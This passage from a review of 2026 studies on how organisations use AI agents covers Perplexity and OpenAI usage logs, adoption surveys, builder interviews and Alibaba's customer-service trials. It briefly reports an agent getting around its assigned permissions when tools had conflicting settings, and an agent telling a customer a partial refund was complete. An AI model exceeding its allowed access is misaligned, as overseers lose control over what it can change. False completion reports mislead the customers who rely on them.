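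To compare the products on the same work, Yang and colleagues looked for users who had sent near-identical opening requests to both between late February and late May 2026. They kept only Computer sessions in which the agent had done something beyond research, such as running code or creating a file. They sampled 10,000 pairs of requests from 8,357 users. Matching requests helps because people tend to give harder jobs to agents, which would otherwise skew the comparison.

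| Measure | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine time per session, mean | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Machine time per session, median | 14 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Sessions with a pause for the user | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions that the user interrupted | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Follow-up messages that check or revise the output | 23.6% | 24.6% |
| Responses followed by medium or high dissatisfaction | 2.9% | 1.3% |
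| Estimated time to complete the task, including human work | 269 minutes | 36 minutes |

Computer runs for much longer without the user, but a slow or wasteful agent would also have long machine times. Users had not handed over everything, because Computer paused to ask for approval in 24.2% of sessions and to ask an open clarifying question in 16.9%. Yang and colleagues interpret the low rate of interruptions as a sign of trust. It could also mean that nobody was watching, since some users they interviewed described starting a task and then stepping away.

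In summarizing the study, Yang describes users as moving "from operator to supervisor", but the follow-up messages only weakly support this. Yang and colleagues classified 15,507 follow-up messages from 1,000 pairs of sessions that each had several turns. The share of messages that checked or revised the output differed by one percentage point between the two sets of sessions. Requests to add something to the output rose from 12.5% to 14.2%. Users may have checked a great deal without typing anything, but the study did not record that.

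The 269 and 36 minutes are estimates, and nobody timed a person doing these tasks. For Search, the researchers counted the actions Computer took and assigned each the time a person would need to do it by hand: 5 minutes to run a terminal command, 10 to edit a file, 15 to write a new one. This assumes that a person would take the same steps as the agent, so if the agent edits a file three times where a person would edit it once, the estimated saving rises. For Computer, they added a fixed 10 minutes of human oversight to the 26 minutes of machine time. Those 10 minutes cover both writing the request and reviewing the result, which looks low for work estimated to take a person more than four hours. The experts in GDPval needed 109 minutes just to review the output of a task of under seven hours.

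Yang and colleagues checked the estimate in several ways. A language model that saw only the request put the human time at 227 minutes. In interviews, 25 Computer users reported speed-ups of between 5 and 300 times. The researchers also varied their assumptions one at a time, and Computer remained faster until the assumed human times were about 7 times too high or oversight took about 24 times as long as assumed. But if people needed a third of the assumed time and oversight also took an hour, the totals would be about 90 minutes with Search and 86 with Computer. Computer probably saves time on many of these tasks, but the evidence doesn't support a figure as precise as 87%.

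The dissatisfaction rates are based on what users did next, such as repeating the request or reporting an error. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* (2026) points out that a user who accepts a polished but flawed document counts as satisfied. If severe failures are harder to notice, as Mittal and colleagues' participants believed, this measure will miss many of the worst ones. The matching may also have biased the comparison, because people sometimes repeat a request when the first answer disappointed them, which would count against whichever product they had tried first.

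Three of the four authors worked for Perplexity, which supplied all the data and made both products. The fourth, Jeremy Yang, was at Harvard when the paper came out, but by late July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab listed him as Perplexity staff in its notice of his talk, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026). Early users of Computer were also disproportionately heavy users and paying subscribers, according to the paper. They may be better than most people at specifying tasks and quicker to check the results.

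### A wider range of work

A lower cost per step can also change which tasks people attempt. In the worked example, a user with a budget of 87 can complete two of the four tasks with the assistant alone, and all four once the agent is available. The longest task, which has ten steps, costs 171 with the assistant and 28 with the agent.

Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in the requests of 8,000 people who used both products. On average, 59% of Computer requests fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of Search requests. The gap ranged from 19 percentage points for people in management to 1 point for those in financial services. However, the researchers inferred each person's occupation from the most common topic of their Search requests. This method makes Search requests match the inferred occupation more often, which could account for some or all of the 9-point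 difference.

They also used a language model to classify one Search request and one Computer request from each of 5,000 users. Half of the Computer requests were for something new, such as a program or a report, compared with 26% of the Search requests. Computer requests needed expertise in 2.40 fields on average, and Search requests in 1.74. Again, the sample included only Computer sessions in which the agent took some action, which favours requests to produce something.

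The researchers report that 23% of Computer requests involved a work task that never appeared in their sample of 5,000 Search requests. They used a US government list of 18,796 tasks, so many would be missing from a sample that size by chance alone. When they grouped the tasks into 2,087 broader activities, the figure fell to 5%, and with 332 groups it was below 1%. People seem to have used Computer on much the same subjects as Search, but more often to produce a document, chart or program.

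People who took up Computer, the agent, kept using Search, the assistant. Yang and colleagues compared 61,913 of them with a similar number of people who had the same type of subscription, main topic and level of Search use but did not take up Computer. The Computer users went on to make about one more Search request per day than the comparison group. The agent may not have caused the increase, because a busy period at work could lead someone both to start using Computer and to search more. But the increase fits the cost model, in which an assistant remains the better choice for short questions.

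## What do organisations hand to agents, and how are those agents built?

Estimates of how many organisations use AI agents range from about 1% to 40%. Researchers surveyed different kinds of organisations at different times and distinguished agents from other AI in different ways. Records of actual use produce other figures, which depend on whether they count people or the amount of text the tools produce.

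### Surveys of organisations

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. It defines agents as AI systems that "act in the real world" and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40% reported that their organisation was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the figure stayed at about 22%.

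An organisation counts towards these figures if it is scaling agents in at least one business function, such as IT or marketing. A large company can therefore be among the 40% even if only one of its departments uses agents. Within any single function, no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents.

McKinsey's respondents also work for unusual organisations. Nearly nine in ten reported regular use of some kind of AI, and more than a third came from the billion-dollar group, which is a tiny minority of all firms. Official surveys try to represent every firm in a country, and their figures are much lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. That figure counts each firm equally. When firms were weighted by number of employees, it rose to 32%.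 About 117,000 businesses replied, but they were only around 10% of those asked, and firms that use AI may have been more or less willing to answer than others.

The wording of the question also affects measured adoption. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), the US Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". Since November 2025 it has asked about "any of its business functions". A furniture maker whose accountant uses AI could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Adoption was around 9% in mid-2025. It was 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Some of that increase probably comes from the new question.

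These American figures cover AI of every kind, but the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked about agents. Interviewers for its *AI Adoption Research* (2026) telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. They found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. The data are now old, and the interviewers spoke to whoever was responsible for technology, who may not know which tools staff use on their own.

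Other official surveys group agents with simpler tools. In Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses reported using AI, and 28.2% of those, or about 5% of all businesses, used "virtual agents or chat bots". That category covers both bots that only give out opening hours and agents that pay refunds. The ONS, the UK's national statistics office, counts firms by the technology they use. In June 2026, 18% of firms with ten or more employees used large language models, a group that presumably includes both firms with agents and firms with plain chatbots.

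### Counting people and counting text

Companies that sell AI tools can measure use directly instead of asking users about it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of two OpenAI products, the agent Codex and the mainly conversational ChatGPT. All six authors worked for OpenAI, two of them as paid contractors.

Their main measure is output tokens, the small units of text that a model generates. They calculated Codex's share of the output tokens that Codex and ChatGPT produced together in the 28 days to 11 June 2026. The share was 63.3% for organisations outside OpenAI, 16.5% for people with individual accounts and 99.8% for OpenAI's own workers. The figures exclude other companies' tools, so they are not shares of all the AI output in an organisation.

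Codex's share of users was much smaller than its share of tokens. Only 17.3% of active users in outside organisations, and fewer than 1% of individual users, had used it at all in those 28 days. The people who do use it produce far more text than everyone else. If nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens with ChatGPT and a tenth engineer generates 91,000 with Codex, Codex accounts for 91% of the group's tokens. Its average share per engineer is only 10%, because nine of the ten don't use it.

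The real figures differ in the same way. Codex produced 88.3% of all tokens generated by engineers in outside organisations, but only 26.8% of the average engineer's tokens. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6% and 1.9%. Someone could quote the 17.6% to argue that agents have taken over legal work, or the 1.9% to argue that lawyers ignore them.

Tokens are also a poor measure of work, because an agent that rewrites a file three times generates about three times as many tokens as one that gets it right the first time. The division between Codex and ChatGPT does not match the division between agents and assistants, since people used Codex for some ordinary conversation and ChatGPT for some tasks that went beyond it. In the week before 11 June, Codex called a tool in 60.3% of its turns (a turn is one request and the system's response to it), while ChatGPT did so in 21.9%.

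| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT, early 2025 | UK businesses that use agentic AI | About 1% |
| Statistics Canada, spring 2026 | Canadian businesses that use "virtual agents or chat bots" | About 5% |
| Johnston and colleagues, June 2026 | Active users in organisations who used Codex | 17.3% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, mid-2026 | Respondents from smaller organisations that are scaling agents | 22% |
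| Tinkoff and colleagues, mid-2026 | Respondents from billion-dollar organisations that are scaling agents | 40% |
| Johnston and colleagues, June 2026 | Output tokens in organisations that came from Codex | 63.3% |

Most requests to Codex concerned software, such as writing, explaining and testing code and keeping engineering systems running. Outside OpenAI, staff in sales, marketing and recruiting often used it to produce documents. OpenAI's own workers also used it for research, planning and data analysis. Johnston and colleagues suggest that use at OpenAI may be a preview of use at other workplaces once the obstacles to adoption are gone. But OpenAI's workers can use the tools without limit, get training in them and often work on the systems themselves, conditions that an insurance company, for example, may never have.

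### Instructions that people publish for agents

Outside researchers usually can't see a company's logs, so Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, used public evidence of delegation from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People who use agents often write "skills" for them, which are text files containing a short description of a task and instructions for doing it. An agent can load the file whenever the task comes up.

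Lee and colleagues use these files to measure "delegated exposure", their term for the extent to which workers have committed an occupation's tasks to AI by building it into a set workflow. Earlier researchers had estimated which tasks AI could do, which tasks existing products could help with, and which tasks people brought to chatbots. Lee and colleagues regard a skill as better evidence than a chatbot conversation that someone meant to hand a task over, because writing a skill takes some effort and a conversation might be idle curiosity.

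They started with 3.8 million skill files, which other researchers had collected in July 2026. They removed files that they could not retrieve, files without instructions, very short descriptions, text in other languages, duplicates, and skills that had nothing to do with work. That left 887,568. They then compared these with 17,951 task statements from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, in four steps:

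1. A small language model converts each skill description and each task statement into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For every pair of a task and a skill, a formula turns the two lists into a similarity score. The score is close to 1 if the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Each task gets its average similarity to all 887,568 skills.
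4. Each occupation gets the average score of its tasks, with more weight on the tasks that matter most in that job.

Computer programmers had the highest score (0.191), followed by software testers (0.187) and management analysts (0.185). Oral surgeons (0.041) and podiatrists (0.045) had the lowest. Scores rose with pay among jobs that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay among jobs that require a master's degree or more, even after Lee and colleagues adjusted for how well existing AI tools suit each occupation. They suggest that the work in these better-paid jobs may be hard to write down in advance, or that professionals may choose not to write it down. Several of the lowest-scoring occupations are well-paid medical specialties that involve a lot of manual work, which may explain part of the pattern.

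A published skill does not prove that anyone used it. Lee and colleagues had the text of each file but no record of an agent running it, and they acknowledge that people also publish skills to demonstrate what agents can do. The index also does not depend on who wrote a file, so a programmer's skill for reviewing contracts raises the score of lawyers even if no lawyer has ever seen it. There is good evidence that people use skills in general, because Johnston and colleagues found that 30.4% of active Codex users in organisations ran at least one in a week. But that figure includes skills that came with the product, and it is not evidence that anyone used a particular file on GitHub.

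The averaging in the third step also gives close matches little weight. If 1,000 people each published a skill that matched one task almost perfectly, with a similarity of 0.9, those skills would add only about 0.001 to the task's score, because the average covers 887,568 skills. A task with no close match can score higher if its wording vaguely resembles a great many skills. This may be why industrial production managers rank seventh, ahead of database administrators.

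The scores agree more closely with estimates of what AI could do than with records of what people use it for. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.56 with an index of technical capability and 0.26 with an index of actual use of Anthropic's Claude. Lee and colleagues argue that people write skills only where the technology can do the job reliably. But at least half of all occupations score zero or nearly zero on the Claude index, so it hardly ranks them, and no other measure could match it closely. Lee and colleagues describe their own index as a record of where early adopters are trying to automate work. It is a useful guide to which tasks people find worth describing to an agent, but it doesn't measure how much work agents are doing.

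### Financial results

Most of the evidence on financial returns covers AI as a whole. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and tax) to AI, including chatbots, agents and older kinds of AI. That share had barely changed in a year, although the share of organisations scaling AI had risen from 38% to 44%. Respondents gave their own judgements, which nobody checked against company accounts.

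About 6% of respondents attributed 5% or more of operating profit to AI and called its effect significant. These "high performers" were more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents in most business functions. Agents may have contributed to their profits, but the group has only 92 people, and their organisations differ from the rest in many other ways. Nearly three-quarters had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the others, and they spent more on AI. Successful companies can also better afford to experiment with agents.

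Individual workers report much larger benefits than their employers do. In the same survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. DSIT found a similar gap in the UK in 2025. Of the businesses that used AI, 56% reported higher productivity among their employees, but 77% had seen no change in revenue. Saving workers' time raises profit only if it helps the company sell more or spend less. Companies do not yet seem to be spending much less on labour. Only 14% of McKinsey's respondents at AI-using organisations reported that AI had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, although 32% had expected this in the 2025 survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which represents ordinary firms better, put the share at 2%.

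AI also costs money to run, and agents generate a lot of tokens. About one in five respondents told McKinsey that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. An agent might save a company work without saving it money. To find out, the company would have to compare the full cost of a delegated task, including review and corrections, with what it paid before. The next study found that few of the teams that build agents make even a simple comparison.

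### How teams build deployed agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked the people who build agents how they work. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with an agent in regular operation and 6 with one in a pilot. They also collected 306 survey responses. Their main analysis uses the 86 responses about deployed agents, which include those in pilots as well as those in regular operation. Most respondents did not state what stage their system had reached, so more than 86 of the 306 responses may concern deployed agents.

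Respondents could skip any question, so most of the percentages come from far fewer than 86 systems:

| Finding | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The agent takes fewer than 5 steps | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| The team uses a model without training it further | 70% | 20 interviews |
| Developers set out the sequence of work in advance | 80% | 20 interviews |
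| People evaluate the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another model evaluates the output | 52% | 31 survey answers |
| The main users are people, as opposed to other software | 92.5% | 67 survey answers |

Many tasks are short. For example, the agent that handled the kettle return in LifeMem's example needed only three tool calls. In some of these systems, a person may therefore step in within ten steps simply because the task is over. But in the interviews, teams also described setting deliberate limits because of difficult problems, unpredictable planning and slow responses.

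Of the 31 teams, 23 (74%) used human judgement as one of their evaluation methods. Pan and colleagues describe these teams as depending primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, so the answers don't establish which one they relied on most. In some cases experts helped to test the agent during development, and in others a person approved each result before anyone acted on it.

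Pan and colleagues argue that human users make direct oversight possible. This is convincing for the 52% of systems that mainly serve an organisation's own employees, who often know the work well enough to spot a mistake. It is less convincing for the 40% that mainly serve outside customers, who may not know the organisation's rules and, as with the kettle refund, are unlikely to object to a mistake in their favour.

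Some systems in the study would not count as agents under stricter definitions. Survey respondents counted the systems they worked on that they would describe as agents, "agentic" or assistants, so some of the 86 systems may only give advice. Of the 20 interviewed teams, 16 had built systems that follow a predefined structure, and Anthropic would probably call many of these workflows rather than agents.

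### Three of the systems

One team's agent helps clinicians request insurance approval and obtain it. The agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It decides how to complete each step but can't change the order of the steps or the goal. A second model then rates its confidence in each response. Experts review the responses with low ratings. They also check a random sample of those with high ratings, because otherwise nobody would notice if the second model were confident in a wrong response.

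This team found it hard to measure whether the agent was right. There was no public data to test it on, so collecting and labelling examples took months. In daily use, an error may go unnoticed until a patient's approval is late or someone loses money. The team also handles medical records, and its contract forbids its model provider from training on them.

Another agent helps engineers when a company's computer systems fail. It investigates the incident, writes a bug report and proposes a plan of action. It can read from the live systems but not change them, so an engineer reviews the report and makes any repair. The team built a software layer that gives the agent only a simplified version of each company tool. The agent uses smaller, cheaper models for simple parts of the work and a more powerful model for harder parts.

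This is an unusual mix under the three tests for delegation described earlier. The company has delegated the diagnosis, because the agent carries out the investigation, but an engineer still does the repair with help. When a service fails at night, the agent can have a diagnosis ready within minutes, but the service stays down until an engineer acts on it.

The third system moves old programs to newer versions of Spark, a tool for processing large amounts of data. It is the only one of the 20 that may explore freely. It works in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the environment where mistakes do no harm, and its changes reach the real system only after they pass automated tests. The team could give this agent more freedom than the other two because software can check its work, while no comparable test exists for whether a treatment is medically necessary.

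### Why teams chose control over capability

The teams had access to strong models and could have let them do more, but held back mainly because they couldn't rely on the agents to behave correctly every time. Of the 29 respondents who ranked their difficulties, 38% put technical performance first, a category that includes reliability, while 3% put governance first. If a team can't automatically check whether an answer is right, keeping runs short limits how much can go wrong before a person reviews the work.

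Several teams removed dangerous options altogether. Six gave their agents read-only access, and three used sandboxes or simulations. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around those permissions when tools and documents had conflicting settings. Read-only access avoids part of that problem, because the agent can't change a record even if it reaches the wrong one.

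Model updates pushed teams towards simple designs too. Teams had tuned their instructions and tests to the behaviour of a particular model, so a newer model could break an agent that had worked well. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. Updates also made teams reluctant to train models on their own data, since they would have to repeat that expensive work with every new version. Most chose a commercial model and wrote better instructions for it.

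Most of these teams did not need instant results, so keeping control of their agents was less of a burden than one might expect. Of 53 respondents, 66% could accept a response time of minutes or longer. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, and some ran requests in batches overnight. Interviewees reported that an agent taking five minutes was still more than ten times as fast as giving the job to a colleague. In such cases, a person can quickly review the result and the team still saves time.

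The evidence for that speed advantage is mostly what the teams told interviewers. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with an alternative such as ordinary software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. Of those who had made a comparison, 83% preferred the agent. The study covered deployed agents, so it probably missed people who had tried an agent and gone back to the old method.

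The same selection affects the study's main lesson. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability through simple, tightly limited designs. The teams they studied did build their agents that way, but failed projects may have used the same designs. When the researchers added prototypes, research systems and retired agents to the data, the typical number of steps went up. Teams may tighten their limits as launch approaches, agents with more freedom may seldom reach launch, or teams may not bother to set limits on prototypes. Following the same projects over time would help separate these explanations.

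The sample also leans towards certain kinds of companies. Pan and colleagues recruited participants through their own professional networks, events about agents and an online course at Berkeley. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams belonged to large or well-established organisations, mostly in the Americas, and needed their employers' permission to take part. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as estimates of how common each practice is.

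### Have agents been running for longer since 2025?

The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which were among the best available in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a limit of ten steps may now be stricter than necessary. Xu and colleagues describe agents in 2026 that can continue a job over several days, but this does not mean that most companies let them.

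Codex logs provide some indirect evidence of longer runs. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each task requested by a small sample of individual users. In December 2025, 2.1% of these users made at least one request estimated to take a person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. The share with at least one request of an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2% over the same period.

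Part of this rise could come from people using Codex more often. If one request in 100 is for an eight-hour job, someone who makes 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of making at least one such request, and someone who makes 40 has about a 33% chance, although the mix of requests is the same. An increase from 2.1% to 25.6% is probably too large for more frequent use to explain fully, so people do seem to be asking for bigger jobs. But these figures measure what users requested, not whether the agent finished the job or worked for long without help.

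Johnston and colleagues also added up how long each person's agents ran per day. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1% of users at OpenAI reached about 71 hours by running several agents at once, equivalent to about three agents working around the clock. Their daily total had grown by nearly 88% since early April, compared with roughly 25% for the heaviest 1% at outside organisations.

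These totals would rise if each run became longer or if people ran more agents in parallel. Parallel runs were common at OpenAI, where nearly 29% of Codex users had five or more agents working at the same time at some point in a week. In outside organisations, about two-thirds of Codex users never ran more than one at a time, so the growth there may come more from longer runs or more frequent use.

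These results are hard to compare with the ten-step figure from 2025. Codex users mostly ask for software, where tests can catch many errors, but Pan and colleagues also studied systems for insurance, customer service and human resources. Pan and colleagues counted steps, while Johnston and colleagues counted hours. A step might be a one-second database search or an hour-long set of software tests, so an agent could run for far longer in 2026 and still stop for a person within ten steps.

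## What happened when one company tested both an assistant and an agent?

Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed had not compared their agent with another way of doing the work. The Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba made such comparisons in 2024, in two experiments with customer service workers who answer messages on its shopping site Taobao. In one experiment, workers got an assistant that suggested replies, and in the other, they supervised an agent that dealt with customers directly. Alibaba chose at random which workers got each system, so later differences between the groups should be due to the system and not to workers who like new tools choosing to use it. University researchers published both sets of results in 2026, with co-authors from Alibaba.

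### Suggested replies for new workers

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 5,940 workers who had been in the job for less than a year (124 days on average). They handled problems that arise after a purchase, such as refunds, exchanges and shipping fees, often in two or three chats at once. From 23 January to 19 February 2024, 2,895 of them saw an extra box on the screen with a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. These workers could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. The other 3,045 worked as before.

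The researchers compared how much the two groups' results changed from the previous four weeks. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9%, or about 3 of 36 seconds in an average chat, and total chat time by 1.1%, or about 5 of 466 seconds. Customer ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change.

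Ni and colleagues attribute the last result to the company's rules, which stayed the same. The assistant helped workers find a solution and put it into words, but it didn't give them new solutions to offer. If the rules forbid a refund, the customer may get a quicker, kinder refusal but still come back the next day.

These are the effects of having access to the assistant, and workers ignored most of its suggestions. On an average day, a worker with access used one in 28.7% of chats. Comparing chats with and without a used suggestion would be misleading, because workers with lower ratings used the assistant more. Ni and colleagues instead divide the effect of access by the amount of use that access caused:

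effect of use = effect of access / increase in the share of chats with a used suggestion

In the data on ratings, access raised the share of chats in which workers used the assistant by 0.228. Dividing the 0.042-point effect of access by 0.228 gives an effect of use of 0.184 points. The same method gives a 27.6% cut in the time to identify the problem and a 4.1% cut in chat time. These figures are for going from using the assistant in no chats to using it in all of them, among workers who use it when they have it. An employer considering switching the assistant on should expect the smaller effects of access.

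The division is valid only if access makes no difference to workers who ignore the suggestions. Ni and colleagues checked this by looking at workers who had access but never used the suggestions. The time these workers took to identify problems hardly changed, as the method requires. But their ratings rose by an estimated 0.039 points, almost as much as the average for everyone with access. That estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so it doesn't refute the method, but it makes the 0.184 figure less reliable than the figures for time. A worker who reads a suggested diagnosis and then types her own reply is counted as not having used the suggestion, though it may well have helped her.

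### Did the assistant make the best workers worse?

Ni and colleagues also divided the workers into fifths by their pre-trial ratings. Access appeared to help the lowest-rated workers a great deal and to harm the highest-rated.

| Workers by earlier rating | Chats with a used suggestion | Estimated effect of access on rating | Change in these workers' own average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.812 | +0.797 |
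| Second | 25.3% | +0.185 | +0.264 |
| Third | 21.9% | +0.076 | +0.135 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | −0.024 (not significant) | +0.029 |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | −0.283 | −0.162 |

In the highest fifth, repeat contacts also rose, by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted these workers' routine. When they used it, they took 9.0% longer to reply and spent an estimated 26.9% more time away in other chats, although the evidence for the second figure is weak. The delays came late in the chat, after the assistant's part was over. More of their customers got in touch again within ten minutes, perhaps because the worker had stopped replying. The researchers found little support for other explanations, such as harder cases, heavier reliance on bad suggestions or more simultaneous chats.

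A simpler possibility, which the analysis may not exclude, is that ratings drifted back toward the average. Someone with unusually high ratings over four weeks has probably had some luck with customers, so her ratings will tend to fall afterwards with or without an assistant. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Comparing treated and control workers within the same fifth would remove this drift, and Ni and colleagues describe their analysis in those terms. However, their regression tables list only daily adjustments common to all workers, with none for each fifth, and the estimated effects closely follow the treated workers' own changes. The implied effect of use in the lowest fifth is also suspiciously large, at 2.1 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The assistant may have narrowed the gap between workers, but probably by less than these estimates suggest.

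### An agent with a supervisor

By August 2024 Alibaba had an agent that could talk to customers itself. It worked out the problem from the order and earlier messages, asked the customer questions, and followed the company's written procedures to resolve the case. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial with 647 workers from 15 to 31 August. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the agent on standard cases and handled all their other chats themselves. The 345 in the control group handled all their chats themselves.

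Standard cases made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats in the data, which cover both groups and include the two weeks before the trial. In one case reproduced in the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The customer wanted to know where the other 55 had gone, but the agent answered whether the system showed the refund as complete. After checking, it told the customer that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker then took over, found that the refund request had left out a service fee, and refunded the rest.

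Wang and colleagues report that the agent reduced chat time on standard cases by 16.8%, but that figure is a difference in logarithms, equivalent to a 15.5% reduction. Customer ratings fell by 0.412 points, about ten times the average gain in the assistant trial. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, but the share was similar in the two groups.

Repeat contacts within seven days rose by an estimated 2.3 percentage points, but the change was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 5 points. When the researchers grouped the chats by hour instead of by day, the estimated rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The agent may well have left a few more problems unsolved than workers did.

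The 15.5% saving in time measures how much shorter the chats were, not how much labour was saved. A worker may spend almost no time on a chat that the agent finishes alone, or may watch it from start to finish.

### What happened when a worker took over

Two programs monitored the agent's chats. One looked for requests that the agent could not handle, and the other for signs of frustration or doubt. Either could transfer the chat to the supervising worker, and workers could also take over on their own initiative. Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 supervised chats with similar ones that control workers had handled alone. The table converts their time estimates from logarithms to percentages.

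| Type of escalation | Supervised chats | Chat time | Rating | Repeat contacts within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical: the request was beyond the agent | 4,879 (44.1%) | +21% | No detectable change (−0.007) | No detectable change (+0.4 points) |
| Emotional: the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful | 954 (8.6%) | +50% | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Started by the worker | 1,362 (12.3%) | +10% | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
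| None | 3,874 (35.0%) | −48% | −0.858 | No detectable change (−0.6 points) |

The agent finished only about a third of these standard cases alone, although Alibaba had selected them as suitable for it. They were 5.8% of all chats, so the agent would have spared a worker about 2% of the total. Payment questions made up 73% of the chats the agent completed, compared with 41% of those with a technical escalation.

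Wang and colleagues concentrate on the emotional escalations, which had the worst results but were few. Multiplying each type's share of chats by its change in rating suggests that more than 60% of the overall fall in ratings came from chats that nobody took over. Customers in those chats were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to how the agent communicated. Another possibility is that the monitoring program missed customers who were annoyed but stayed polite. Either way, better takeovers would not have helped most of the customers who were less satisfied.

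### Why did late takeovers fail?

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the chat, after several fruitless exchanges. Technical escalations and those that workers started came earlier, while customers were still fairly calm. Workers handled 65% of the conversation on average after a technical escalation, but only 43% after an emotional one, when they had to deal with both the customer's unsolved problem and a grievance about how the company had treated her.

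Workers also put in less effort after emotional escalations. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after technical escalations. Their messages, as scored by a language model, showed fewer attempts to ask questions, offer solutions and take the initiative, but about as much empathy. Lauren Lu, a co-author of both studies, argues in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to win back an angry customer. Psychologists call this learned helplessness, the belief that one's actions make no difference.

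That is a guess about what workers were thinking, and their pay offers another reason. Alibaba adjusted workers' pay for service quality in ordinary chats, but for standard cases it paid a flat amount per chat, whoever resolved it. So a worker with three chats open had little financial reason to spend extra time on a furious customer the agent had passed on. The flat rate also applied to technical escalations, so it can't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of escalation, but it would matter most in the cases that needed the most work.

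Customers may also distrust a worker who takes over from a chatbot. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes an experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 workers and over 250,000 conversations. Workers with an assistant replied 22% faster, which customers usually liked. But after a chatbot had failed to help, very fast replies made customers suspect they were still talking to a machine, and a longer delay improved their mood. Faster replies also did little for repeat complaints, because many came from recurring faults, such as late deliveries, that no reply could fix.

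The comparison behind the table can't show how much harm the late takeovers did. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but the type of escalation depended on how each chat went. Wang and colleagues matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's earlier performance and the mood of the customer's first message, but they could not match on what would have happened later.

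Suppose that 10 in 100 customers lose patience no matter who serves them, and the monitoring program picks out those ten among the agent's chats. The ten matched chats began the same way, but on average only one of their customers lost patience. The agent's ten chats will therefore have worse ratings, even if the agent was as good as a worker and every takeover went well. Some of the 0.928-point drop is probably due to this selection. To measure the effect of timing, Alibaba would have to randomly vary how early the program alerts a worker.

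The same reasoning makes the result for chats without an escalation more convincing. Nothing went noticeably wrong in these chats, so their ratings should have been better than those of their matches, but they were much worse. Their 48% reduction in time is probably too high, since chats that stay simple are short under any arrangement. Another sign that the matching is imperfect is that the four time effects, weighted by the number of chats, average a reduction of about 9%, well short of the 15.5% in the randomised comparison.

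Wang and colleagues consider having specialists do the supervision, since they might notice trouble sooner. But these specialists would deal with frustrated customers all day and could become less familiar with ordinary cases. Having the same workers do both supervision and ordinary service avoids these problems, and in the trial it seemed to have an unexpected benefit.

### The workers' other chats

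Workers who supervised the agent got ratings 0.091 points higher on the chats they handled themselves and finished those chats 1.8% faster. These chats were 94.2% of the total, so the gain on them offset the loss on standard cases. Across all chats, ratings did not change significantly and chat time fell by about 3%.

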